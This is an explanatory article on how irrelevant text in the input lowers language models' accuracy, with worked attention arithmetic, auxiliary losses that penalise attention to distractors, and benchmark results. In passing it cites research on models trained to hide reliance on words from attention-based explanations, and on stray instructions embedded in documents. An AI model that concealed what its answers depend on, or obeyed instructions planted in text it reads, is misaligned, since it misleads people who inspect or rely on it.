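# Distraction by irrelevant text in neural sequence models, and training penalties on attention to it

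## What distractors, attention and auxiliary losses are

Language models often answer questions less accurately when their input also contains irrelevant text, called a distractor. Irrelevant images are also distractors for models that accept images. Distractors are common in ordinary use. For example, a search tool may return a passage on the wrong subject, or an old conversation may stay in the input after the user has moved on. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares four families of remedy: rewording the prompt, controlling what enters the input, and two kinds of further training. A more specialised kind of training uses attention, the calculation by which a model gathers information from different parts of its input. It inserts irrelevant text on purpose and penalises the model's attention to that text.

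In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model a grade-school arithmetic problem. Maria's soap costs $8 a bar and a bar lasts two months, so how much will she spend on soap in a year? The model correctly answered $48, the price of six bars. They then added a sentence saying that Maria's neighbour buys new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months, which doesn't change the answer, but the model now got it wrong. When prompted to reason step by step, it repeated the sentence about the neighbour and then multiplied $8 by 12, as though a bar lasted one month, to get $96. When prompted to split the problem into smaller questions, it used the 10 from the neighbour's shopping and got $960. When prompted to write a short program, it wrote one that charged Maria for 24 bars, or $192.

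Only the $960 answer uses the irrelevant number. The other two look like ordinary slips, and only a comparison with the clean problem connects them to the added sentence. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of error on synthetic problems. Irrelevant context disrupted the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic within them.

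Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5, which are long out of date, but irrelevant text also distracts newer models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) give the example of a boy who picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, five of which are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In January 2026, *DAGGER* reported that reasoning models' scores on maths problems fell by between 14.2 and 19.9 percentage points when distractors were added.

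### From tokens to logits

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the position's vector, so information a position receives in an early layer can remain available to later layers.

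The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so the content of the distracting sentence about the neighbour can reach the position where the model predicts Maria's total only through attention, either directly or by way of other positions.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

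Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, use logits to measure distraction in a small example. Their input is "The capital of Germany is", which a model should continue with "Berlin". Putting "Computers are useful." in front lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the first drop cuts the term for "Berlin" to a third and the second cuts it to a tenth. The probability of "Berlin" also depends on the other logits, and it would not change if every logit fell by the same amount.

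For that reason, it often helps to look at the difference between logits. *MoGround* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, uses the margin, which is the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The margin measured on the image alone predicted well which correct answers became wrong when an irrelevant caption was added.

### Attention, with numbers

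The formula now in general use comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer. From the vector at each position the model computes three further vectors by means of learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query of the position that is gathering information meets the keys of the positions it can draw on. For a query q and positions numbered j, the calculation has three steps:

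score: s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

weight: a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

output: o = Σ_j a_j v_j

The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Without the division, scores tend to grow large when d is large, and the gradients of softmax become so small that training barely changes the attention weights. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) also calls these scores "logits" because they go into a softmax, but they are different from the next-token scores of the same name.

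Suppose the position about to produce Maria's total has the query (1, 1, 1, 1) and can attend to only three tokens: "8" from the price of the soap, and "10" and "neighbour" from the irrelevant sentence. The vectors are invented and far shorter than those in a real model; Vaswani and colleagues used queries and keys with 64 entries. Since d = 4, each dot product is divided by √4 = 2.

| Token | Key | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
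|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| "10" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 4) |
| "neighbour" | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 2) |

The output is 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 4) + 0.090 × (0, 2), or about (2.66, 1.16). If "8" had been the only token, its weight would have been 1 and the output would have been (4, 0). The distractors diluted the contribution of "8" from 4 to 2.66 and added content of their own, the 1.16 in the second component.

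Attention mass is the sum of the attention weights on a chosen set of tokens. Here the mass on the two distractor tokens is 0.245 + 0.090 = 0.335, about a third. If training lowered their scores from 1 and 0 to −2 and −3, the mass would shrink to 0.024 and the output would become (3.90, 0.08), close to what "8" alone would give. The mass would never reach zero, because softmax gives every finite score some weight. Small weights on many tokens can still add up. Setting a score to minus infinity removes the connection completely. Transformers that generate text do this to keep each position from using later tokens. Researchers also do it to see what a model's answer depends on, which is called attention knockout.

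A real model computes many separate attention values for the same sentence. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and each head uses its own matrices to compute its own attention weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. In the models that Kukreja and colleagues tested, ten heads were roughly 1% of the total, so there were about a thousand in total. Each head also has a separate set of weights for every position that gathers information. Anyone who reports an attention mass therefore has to choose which heads and positions to count.

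Studies measure this attention differently. Kukreja and colleagues sum each head's attention from the last position of the prompt to the inserted text. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, sum attention over a list of designated words and average over all test examples. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, study models that answer questions about one image while others are present, and report the relevant image's share of the attention that goes to images. In their main model, about 10 to 15% of the attention from the question's words went to images. With five distractor images in the input, the relevant image received only 23 to 39% of that portion. Most of the image attention therefore went to distractors, but this was only around a tenth of all the attention from the question's words.

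### Recurrent networks and transformers

Attention is older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) added it to a recurrent network, which processes a text one token at a time and updates a running state. Earlier recurrent translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new model kept a vector for every source word and took a weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. A small neural network computed a score for each source word, and a softmax turned the scores into weights. The transformer uses the same softmax and weighted sum but computes the scores with a dot product.

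Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and made attention the core of the model. Experiments on distraction use both designs. Xing and Gulla (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Context Attention Distribution on Multi-Turn Response Generation*, trained a recurrent dialogue model, an LSTM (long short-term memory), while Pruthi and colleagues tested recurrent models alongside the transformer BERT. Results from one design may not hold for the other, because the running state in a recurrent network also carries information from word to word, so attention is only one way a distractor can affect the answer.

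### Task loss, auxiliary loss and penalty weight

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to lower a loss, which measures how wrong its output is. For a language model, the usual task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. This loss depends only on that probability, so two models that give "48" the same probability receive the same loss, even if one puts a third of its attention on the neighbour.

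An auxiliary loss is a second term that expresses some further preference about the model. When the preference concerns attention, the total is

L = L_task + λ · L_attention

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the second term counts. The formulas in actual use vary, but for illustration L_attention can simply be the attention mass on the distractors. With a task loss of 0.69 and a mass of 0.335, the total is 0.69 when λ is 0, about 0.73 when λ is 0.1 and about 1.03 when λ is 1. The penalty weight works like an exchange rate. Take a change to the model that lowers the mass by 0.3 but raises the task loss by 0.06. It lowers the total only if λ is greater than 0.2. With a very small λ, training has little reason to move attention at all, and with a very large one it can pay to give up correct answers for the sake of tidy attention weights.

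Computing L_attention requires labels that show which tokens are distractors, and the easiest way to get them is to insert the distractors deliberately. Xing and Gulla inserted random utterances from other conversations into each training dialogue and marked which utterances were foreign with a list of ones and zeros. They added the resulting attention loss to the loss for the model's reply, which amounts to a λ of 1. The model received no such list at test time. Pruthi and colleagues tried λ at 0, 0.1 and 1 for a different purpose, to test whether a model could give certain words very little attention and still rely on them.

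Researchers can add an auxiliary loss when they train a model from scratch, as Xing and Gulla did, or during fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The loss does not have to concern attention. Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a loss that grows when its answers with and without distractor images differ.

### Irrelevant text, false claims and stray instructions

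Irrelevant text is one of at least three kinds of unwanted input, and work on "distraction" does not always distinguish them. A second kind asserts a false answer. In the example from Kukreja and colleagues, putting "The capital of Germany is Munich." before the question lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.6, only slightly more than the 2.3 for the longer sentence about computers. But a model should treat the two sentences differently. It can safely ignore the one about computers, but a sentence that contradicts what it learned in training may be either an error or recent news. A model that disregarded every such sentence would be of little use with documents written after its training.

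The third kind of distractor gives a competing instruction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests this with tasks such as translating or polishing a text that has three instruction-like fragments among its ordinary sentences, such as a hint about output format or a preference for some language. Fragments like these turn up in real documents without anyone planting them as an attack. A penalty on attention would be the wrong tool here, because a model translating a document must attend to the stray instruction to translate it, without obeying it.

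What follows is mainly about irrelevant text, because that is the case where low attention is at least a plausible goal. The category has unclear boundaries, though, because text that is strictly irrelevant can still help a model. "The capital of France is Paris." has no strict bearing on the capital of Germany, yet it raised the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a similar case, in which Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" when asked to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, but a sentence about Russian in Russia moved it towards Spanish. A distractor in the ordinary sense has to be off the subject as well as useless.

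Distractors also vary in how irrelevant they are. The remark about five small kiwis is still about kiwis, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark did call for a subtraction. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared misleading remarks of this kind with neutral filler of the same length containing the same number. The filler lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when models answered directly and by 5.2 when they reasoned step by step. The misleading remarks lowered it by roughly 1.5 and 2 times as much, respectively. Filler without digits had no detectable effect. This is consistent with the finding about computers and Berlin, because a logit can fall considerably before the answer changes.

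## How distraction is measured and how large it is

The standard way to measure distraction is to give a model the same question twice, once on its own and once with a distractor that doesn't change the correct answer. The model's distractibility is the drop in accuracy over many such pairs. Because both conditions use the same questions, the drop can't be due to one set being harder than the other.

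Researchers report the drop in accuracy either in percentage points or as a share of accuracy without the irrelevant text, and the two measures can rank methods differently. When Shi and colleagues showed Codex one worked example before each problem, an irrelevant sentence cut its accuracy from 95.0% to 72.4%, a loss of 22.6 points, or 24% of the original score. Without a worked example, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 29.0%, a smaller loss in points (15) but a larger share of the original score (34%). Some research on dialogue models instead uses an attention ratio, which measures the model's attention weights rather than its answers.

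### What the comparison must control

The design works only if the distractor is irrelevant. If it hints at the answer, the measured loss will be too small, and if it makes the question ambiguous, the loss will be too large. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that their added sentences left the solutions unchanged. The longer distractors in *The Intrusion Pathway* were Wikipedia paragraphs, and an automatic filter rejected any that contained the correct answer, the subject of the question, or a word close in meaning to the answer.

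Ambiguity in a test, which can be mistaken for distraction, is harder to catch. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could retrieve a number from a text. Adding up to 100 distractors with other numbers under other labels, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy. But when the distractors repeated the relevant sentence word for word and changed only the number, accuracy fell almost to zero. With one such copy among 50 distractors it was 67%, and with two it was 33%. Unless the prompt contained some further clue, nothing marked the original sentence as the right one. Guessing among the candidates would give 50% and 33%, and with only 15 trials per result, the measured figures are hard to tell apart from guessing.

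The irrelevant sentences therefore have to vary in how close their topic is to the question, without making the answer ambiguous. *The Intrusion Pathway* compared sentences about physics, another country, and a different fact about the same country. All three kinds lowered the logit of the correct answer.

Added text also makes the input longer, which can lower accuracy by itself. A control input of equal length separates this effect from distraction. Examples are the neutral filler in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* and, in experiments with images, a blank picture.

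The choice of distractor also affects the size of the performance loss. The main experiments in *The Intrusion Pathway* used the most damaging distractor for each question, which is useful for studying how distraction works but overstates the harm a typical distractor does. With a random distractor, or the same sentence for every question, the pattern inside the model was similar but the harm was smaller.

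Finally, many test items can come from few questions. Shi and colleagues generated 58,052 problems from 100 originals, and results on variants of the same problem tend to be correlated. *A Four-Stage Decomposition* accounts for this by first averaging over the variants of each problem outline, then computing the uncertainty across outlines.

### Early experiments

Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, tested whether models could still use a fact when other text followed it. A typical item read "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is", and the model had to prefer "Paris" to the other capitals on a list. They then added distractors, such as that Rowan lives in Indonesia or drives a car. They ran the full set of 40,928 items, which covered countries, professions, monuments and sports, on eight versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They kept only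 base items that every model answered correctly.

One related distractor, such as another country, sharply reduced accuracy in most cases. A second or third reduced it little further, and some models' accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy stayed very high with unrelated distractors, but this was partly a result of the scoring. An answer counted as wrong only if the model gave another capital a higher probability than Paris, and a sentence about driving doesn't suggest another capital. Pandia and Ettinger therefore also divided the probability of the correct word with distractors by its probability without them. This ratio fell steadily as they added unrelated distractors, so the models became less confident even where their answers stayed correct.

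The distractor's position also mattered. When the question was about Rowan and the sentence about Sebastian came first, a single distractor no longer caused a sharp drop in any model except the smallest GPT-2. A related distractor was most harmful when it came after the person the question was about.

Shi and colleagues tested reasoning instead of single facts. They built a benchmark called GSM-IC (grade-school math with irrelevant context) from 100 arithmetic problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, adding one irrelevant sentence immediately before the question. The added sentences varied in whether they were on the problem's topic, whether they mentioned one of its characters, and whether their number was similar in size to the numbers in the problem. The experiments used a sample of 4,000 of the resulting problems.

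| Codex prompting method | Clean | With distractor | With distractor and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, one worked example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| Splitting into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 |
| Writing a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Step by step, no worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 |

The instruction in the last column was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." It helped every method but recovered less than a quarter of the loss for the first two and even less for the others. GPT-3.5 gained 2.9 points from it when reasoning step by step and 0.4 when splitting the problem. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts did more, raising Codex's step-by-step score to 88.1%. This method also raises scores on clean problems, so not all of that gain comes from resisting distractors.

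The topic of the irrelevant sentence affected accuracy more than the name or number in it. With step-by-step prompting, Codex solved 80.7% of problems when the sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Accuracy was 8.3 percentage points lower when the sentence used a character's name from the problem than when it used a new name, and the size of the number made a difference of 4.4 percentage points.

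Shi and colleagues also measured the percentage of original problems that a method solved in every variant. Step-by-step prompting achieved only 6%. The test is very strict because each original had about 40 variants in the sample. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 40 right for only about 30% of problems.

The choice of problems also biased the result towards drops in accuracy. Accuracy without distractors was already 95%, so adding a distractor could change many correct answers to wrong ones but could correct very few.

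### More distractors and longer problems

GSM-IC adds one sentence at a time. Yang and colleagues built a second benchmark, GSM-DC (grade-school math with distracting context), to control the number of distractors and the length of the reasoning separately. Each problem starts as a graph whose nodes are quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it. A program finds the chain of nodes that leads to the answer and then adds nodes outside that chain, so the distractors cannot change the solution. Templates then turn the graph into sentences.

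In a short example, Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, and the number of Zion Markets in Science Park is one more than that. The question is how many Zion Markets Science Park has, and the answer is 4. A distractor might relate the numbers of two kinds of shop on Engineering Campus. It has the same form as the useful sentences and can be identified as irrelevant only by tracing which quantities the answer depends on.

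Because the program has the correct chain, it can check each step of a model's solution. Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct, whereas path accuracy requires only the right quantities and dependencies. Final answers are less informative because the problems use arithmetic modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by five counts, so a guess is right one time in five.

On problems with five reasoning steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. These figures start from one distractor, so they leave out any accuracy lost to the first one. They also combine the effects of more distractors and longer input.

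Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and δ grows with the number of steps. For Grok-3-Beta, δ was about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five, so doubling the distractors would multiply the error rate by 1.08 at two steps and 1.40 at five. The formula can't hold over the whole range, because one distractor at five steps gave an error rate of 57%, and an exponent of 0.49 would push that past 100% by the fourth distractor. The safer conclusion is that adding distractors raises the error rate more on longer problems.

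They also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 of these problems, and this experiment does include a clean comparison. After training only on problems without distractors, the model's step accuracy on problems of up to 15 steps was 82.0% without distractors and 35.9% with them. After training with the largest numbers of distractors, the scores were 82.3% and 78.0%. Training with distractors therefore cut the gap from 46 points to 4 without any penalty on attention, at least for distractors made from the same templates.

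### "Lost in the Noise"

*Lost in the Noise* measured distraction on a wider range of tasks than school arithmetic. It added distractors to eleven existing tests, covering questions about retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (such as social bias and a desire for self-preservation) and the use of software tools in customer service. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 examples in each of four conditions: no distractor, a random document, a random chat history, and a "hard negative", which is text that resembles the question but is supposed to offer no help. A language model checked that the synthetic hard negatives neither changed nor revealed the answer, and 2.7% of the examples were removed as a result.

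The table gives each model's average over the eleven tests.

| Model | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
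| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from the small model in the last row, which was already the weakest on clean inputs. It also depends on the harmonic mean, an average that very low scores pull down sharply. With hard negatives, the model's score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for most of the drop in its harmonic mean. The ordinary mean of the same scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the loss is 38% with the harmonic mean and 29% with the ordinary mean.

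These are still large losses, but they vary widely by task. Hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on one test with retrieved documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On the social-bias test, they lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 93.0 to 33.7. The paper's text attributes this drop to random distractors, but its results table shows scores of 87.0 with random documents and 85.0 with random chats.

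Some of the hard negatives were also probably not strictly irrelevant. The retrieval tests used the misleading documents that came with the original benchmarks, and the paper describes the hard negatives for one science test as "conflicting". Some of the loss may therefore come from false claims. The random documents and chats are better evidence of the effect of irrelevant text, although those tests didn't control for length.

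As distractors became more similar to the question, the models became less accurate and wrote more reasoning. Tools such as a search function and a calculator helped on clean inputs, but when distractors were present, models with tools did worse than models without them.

### Attention and wrong answers

*Lost in the Noise* measured how much Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended to irrelevant text while it answered simple arithmetic problems. The problems came from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One begins "You have a cat and a dog" and includes an irrelevant sentence about the probability that the animals have certain weights. Strong attention to the irrelevant text was far more common when the model's answer was wrong.

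This is a correlation, because the experiment compared problems the model got right with problems it got wrong and didn't change the attention to see what followed. A harder problem or a more tempting distractor could cause both the attention and the error. The error could also come first, since a reasoning model that starts to use the animals' weights early on may keep attending to that sentence while it works through the wrong calculation. *Lost in the Noise* also acknowledges that a model may attend to a distractor in order to reject it. An experiment that lowered attention to the distractor and left everything else alone would give better evidence of a cause. The analysis also covered only one small model and one set of problems.

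The paper's proposed remedy is a rationale-aware reward (RARE) for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model receives one reward for a correct final answer and another for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A second language model compares that part with a reference and sets the second reward to one or zero. RARE does not constrain the attention weights, so a model could attend heavily to a distractor, reject it and still receive both rewards.

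RARE gave a higher average score than rewarding only correct answers in all nine comparisons, which covered three models and three kinds of distractor. Its gain over the untrained model varied widely. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gain was between 2.1% and 6.9%. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports a rise from 35.7 to 55.5, or 55%, but the eleven scores it lists have a harmonic mean of about 45, which would make the gain 25%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, lowered the average in eight of the nine comparisons.

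The comparison lists only scores with distractors, so some of the gain could come from a generally better model. The paper's more direct evidence is that the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell as RARE training went on.

### Models released in 2026

More recent models can look almost unaffected by irrelevant text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They mostly turned reasoning off, or used the lowest setting if a model didn't allow that. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for gpt-5.5 and 2.1 points for gpt-5.4.

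In these averages, gains on some questions offset losses on others. If a model's chance of answering one question correctly falls from 100% to 50% while its chance on another rises from 50% to 100%, its average accuracy is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change on each question, regardless of direction, and called this instability. They also computed the average drop in accuracy among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Because models can give different answers to identical inputs, they sampled 20 answers per question in each condition and subtracted the change that random variation alone would produce.

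The results below are for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. All columns after the first are in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average change | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
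| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero between models, so testing one model didn't show which questions were vulnerable in another. Even ten tokens of invented words had some effect. A low reasoning setting brought gpt-5.4 close to gpt-5.5, but raising it further didn't reliably help on the worst-affected questions.

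Invented words are a mild test because they share no subject with the question. When Zhang and colleagues instead used earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark, gpt-5.4's instability was higher than with any other kind of text they tried. Distracting text can also change how long models reason. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reasoned for less time when a long unrelated text, Shakespeare's plays, came before the problem. *Lost in the Noise* found the opposite with distractors that resembled the question.

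On school arithmetic, the old losses seem to have shrunk for many models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested irrelevant additions on 100 such problems, and only gpt-4o-mini, the small model in the comparison, collapsed. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* ran the hardest GSM-IC problems on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and found that accuracy didn't decline as they reasoned for longer, though this doesn't measure how much the distractors lowered accuracy. Progress on maths problems is uneven, since *DAGGER* reported losses for reasoning models.

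Larger models aren't always more resistant to distraction. Pandia and Ettinger found that larger models were mostly more robust, but they often did worse than smaller ones on the stray instructions in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, by up to 30 points.

Irrelevant text also caused large losses in at least one new model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports tests of an 80-billion-parameter model on factual questions, with and without related documents that lacked the answer. Adding the documents cut the model's score by 30 to 40%, even though earlier training on long texts had improved its results on standard long-input tests. Further training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%.

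## Why irrelevant text changes a model's answer

A distractor can lower accuracy by taking up attention, even if it doesn't suggest a wrong answer. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so any weight on a distractor leaves less for the rest of the input.

### Dilution

Suppose a head gives two relevant tokens a score of 3 and each of *n* distractor tokens a score of 0. In the softmax, a relevant token then counts for e³, or about 20.1, and a distractor for e⁰, which is 1. The attention mass on the distractors is then

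distractor mass = n / (n + 2e³) ≈ n / (n + 40.2)

| Distractor tokens | Mass on distractors | Weight of each relevant token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 71% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 2% |

In every row, a relevant token has 20 times the weight of a single distractor. The head ranks the tokens correctly, but the distractors can together outweigh the relevant tokens because there are so many of them. To keep the distractors' total share of attention at 20% as *n* grows from 10 to 1,000, the head would have to raise the relevant tokens' score from 3 to about 7.6, an increase of 2.3 for each tenfold increase in distractors.

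The effect of distractors on the head's output depends on their value vectors. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the output is a weaker version of the relevant content. If the vectors are similar, as they might be in a long passage on one subject, they add up to a strong signal of their own.

Many attention heads in trained models give a large share of their attention to the first token of the input, which usually has little to do with the question. Researchers call this token an attention sink. A distractor can take attention from the sink without reducing the attention on the relevant tokens.

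Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, measured all three shares of attention in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model answered factual questions from 20 documents, only one of which was labelled as containing the answer. For each of the model's 672 attention heads, the researchers averaged the share of attention on the relevant document while the model wrote its answer. Only 37 heads averaged more than 10%. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads contextual heads.

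When the relevant document was the only one in the input, the top contextual head gave it 55.5% of its attention and gave the sink 18.7%. With 19 other documents added, the relevant document received 20.9%, the sink 10.5% and the other documents 51.6% in total. Dilution alone would have shrunk every earlier share by the same factor, leaving the relevant document with about 27%. The next four heads show a similar shortfall. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over many questions, but it suggests that the extra documents also changed the scores.

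### Changing the attention directly

Attention in the contextual heads differed between right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues compared only questions that the model could answer from the relevant document alone. When it also answered correctly with all 20 documents, the top head gave the relevant document 29.0% of its attention and the most attended distractor 12.5%. When it answered wrongly, the relevant document got 10.6% and the most attended distractor 20.2%.

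They then changed the attention to test whether this would change the answers. If a head gave the relevant document an attention mass of π, they replaced it with π^τ and rescaled the other weights to keep the total at 1. With τ = 0.1, a mass of 0.209 becomes about 0.86. Doing this in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%. Pushing the mass close to zero in the same heads lowered accuracy to 32.0%, not far above the 27.6% that the model scored with no relevant document at all. A milder boost to fewer than 20 random heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3%.

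This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation between attention and wrong answers in *Lost in the Noise*. But the boosted model beat the 84.7% that the unboosted model scored with the relevant document alone, so the boost did more than undo distraction. It gave the document more attention than these heads had given it even without competitors, and it relied on a label marking where the answer was. Boosting more heads reduced accuracy, which fell below its starting point with 600 heads at τ = 0.1.

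To avoid needing the label, Zhu and colleagues learned two vectors for each attention head, called focus directions, which they added to the head's queries and keys. They trained the vectors to maximise the attention mass on the relevant document and kept the model's own weights fixed. This is a small-scale form of attention supervision, which means training with a loss on attention weights. Adding the vectors raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%.

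The extra attention came mainly from the attention sink, while the distractors kept their share and sometimes gained a little. Because the training inputs contained only the relevant document, the loss never trained the model to move attention away from distractors. At full strength, the same vectors cut accuracy to 45.8%. On a broader set of tests with 32,000-token inputs, the best of four settings raised the overall average by less than one point for each of five models.

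### Unrelated documents in training

Language models are trained with a great deal of irrelevant text in their context. To save computation, developers commonly join unrelated documents end to end to fill sequences of a fixed length. Each token can usually attend to everything before it, including earlier documents on other subjects.

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same documents, combined in different ways. They combined documents at random for one model, by source (such as Wikipedia or GitHub) for another, and by similarity, using a search method, for a third. A fourth model could not attend from one document to another.

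They then joined two random documents, the first of them 256 tokens long, and measured how much attention the second gave to the first. In the models that could attend across documents, the share fell as the second document went on, but it was still 45 to 52% up to its 256th token. Attention spread evenly over all 512 tokens would have given 50%. The sink may inflate the figure, since the first token of the sequence belongs to the unrelated document. Still, the model trained on similar documents gave the unrelated one less attention than the other two models did. When a line break separated the documents, the model trained with blocking gave it the least.

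Blocking also improved results. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, average perplexity (lower is better) fell from 9.07 with random combinations to 8.08. The average score on reading and retrieval tasks rose from 29.6% to 33.2%, and the score on questions answered from memory rose from 8.0% to 11.0%. Training took about 4% longer. Some of the perplexity gain may be due to familiarity, because the test presented each document on its own, as the blocked model had seen them. A more direct test of distraction used 30 documents, one of which held the answer. Blocking and matching both tended to help when that document was near the beginning or the middle.

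These results concern small models, and Zhao and colleagues warn that larger ones might behave differently. The models trained on random combinations of documents saw the most irrelevant text but ignored it least, which complicates the idea that models learn to ignore such text just by seeing a lot of it. By contrast, the small Llama model that Yang and colleagues trained on maths problems with distractors did learn to resist them. In those problems a distractor was an obvious source of wrong steps, whereas an unrelated earlier document may do little harm to most next-word predictions.

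### Contextual entrainment

Distractors dilute the relevant content and also contribute content of their own. *Llama See, Llama Do* identifies a very general form of the second effect, called contextual entrainment, in which the model assigns a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the input, even one unrelated to the question.

The experiments placed a short context before a factual question and tracked the logit of one token from that context. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the correct continuation was "orange".

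| Type of context | Example | Token followed |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| False | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, every type of context raised the logit of the token it repeated. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The tokens typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. A hundredfold rise from 0.00001 gives only 0.001, so entrainment will rarely change an answer by itself when the model is confident. It matters more when the repeated token was already a plausible answer.

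In induction, a better-known kind of copying, a model that has seen A followed by B tends to predict B when A appears again. Entrainment doesn't need a cue like the second A, as the single word "Promotion" shows.

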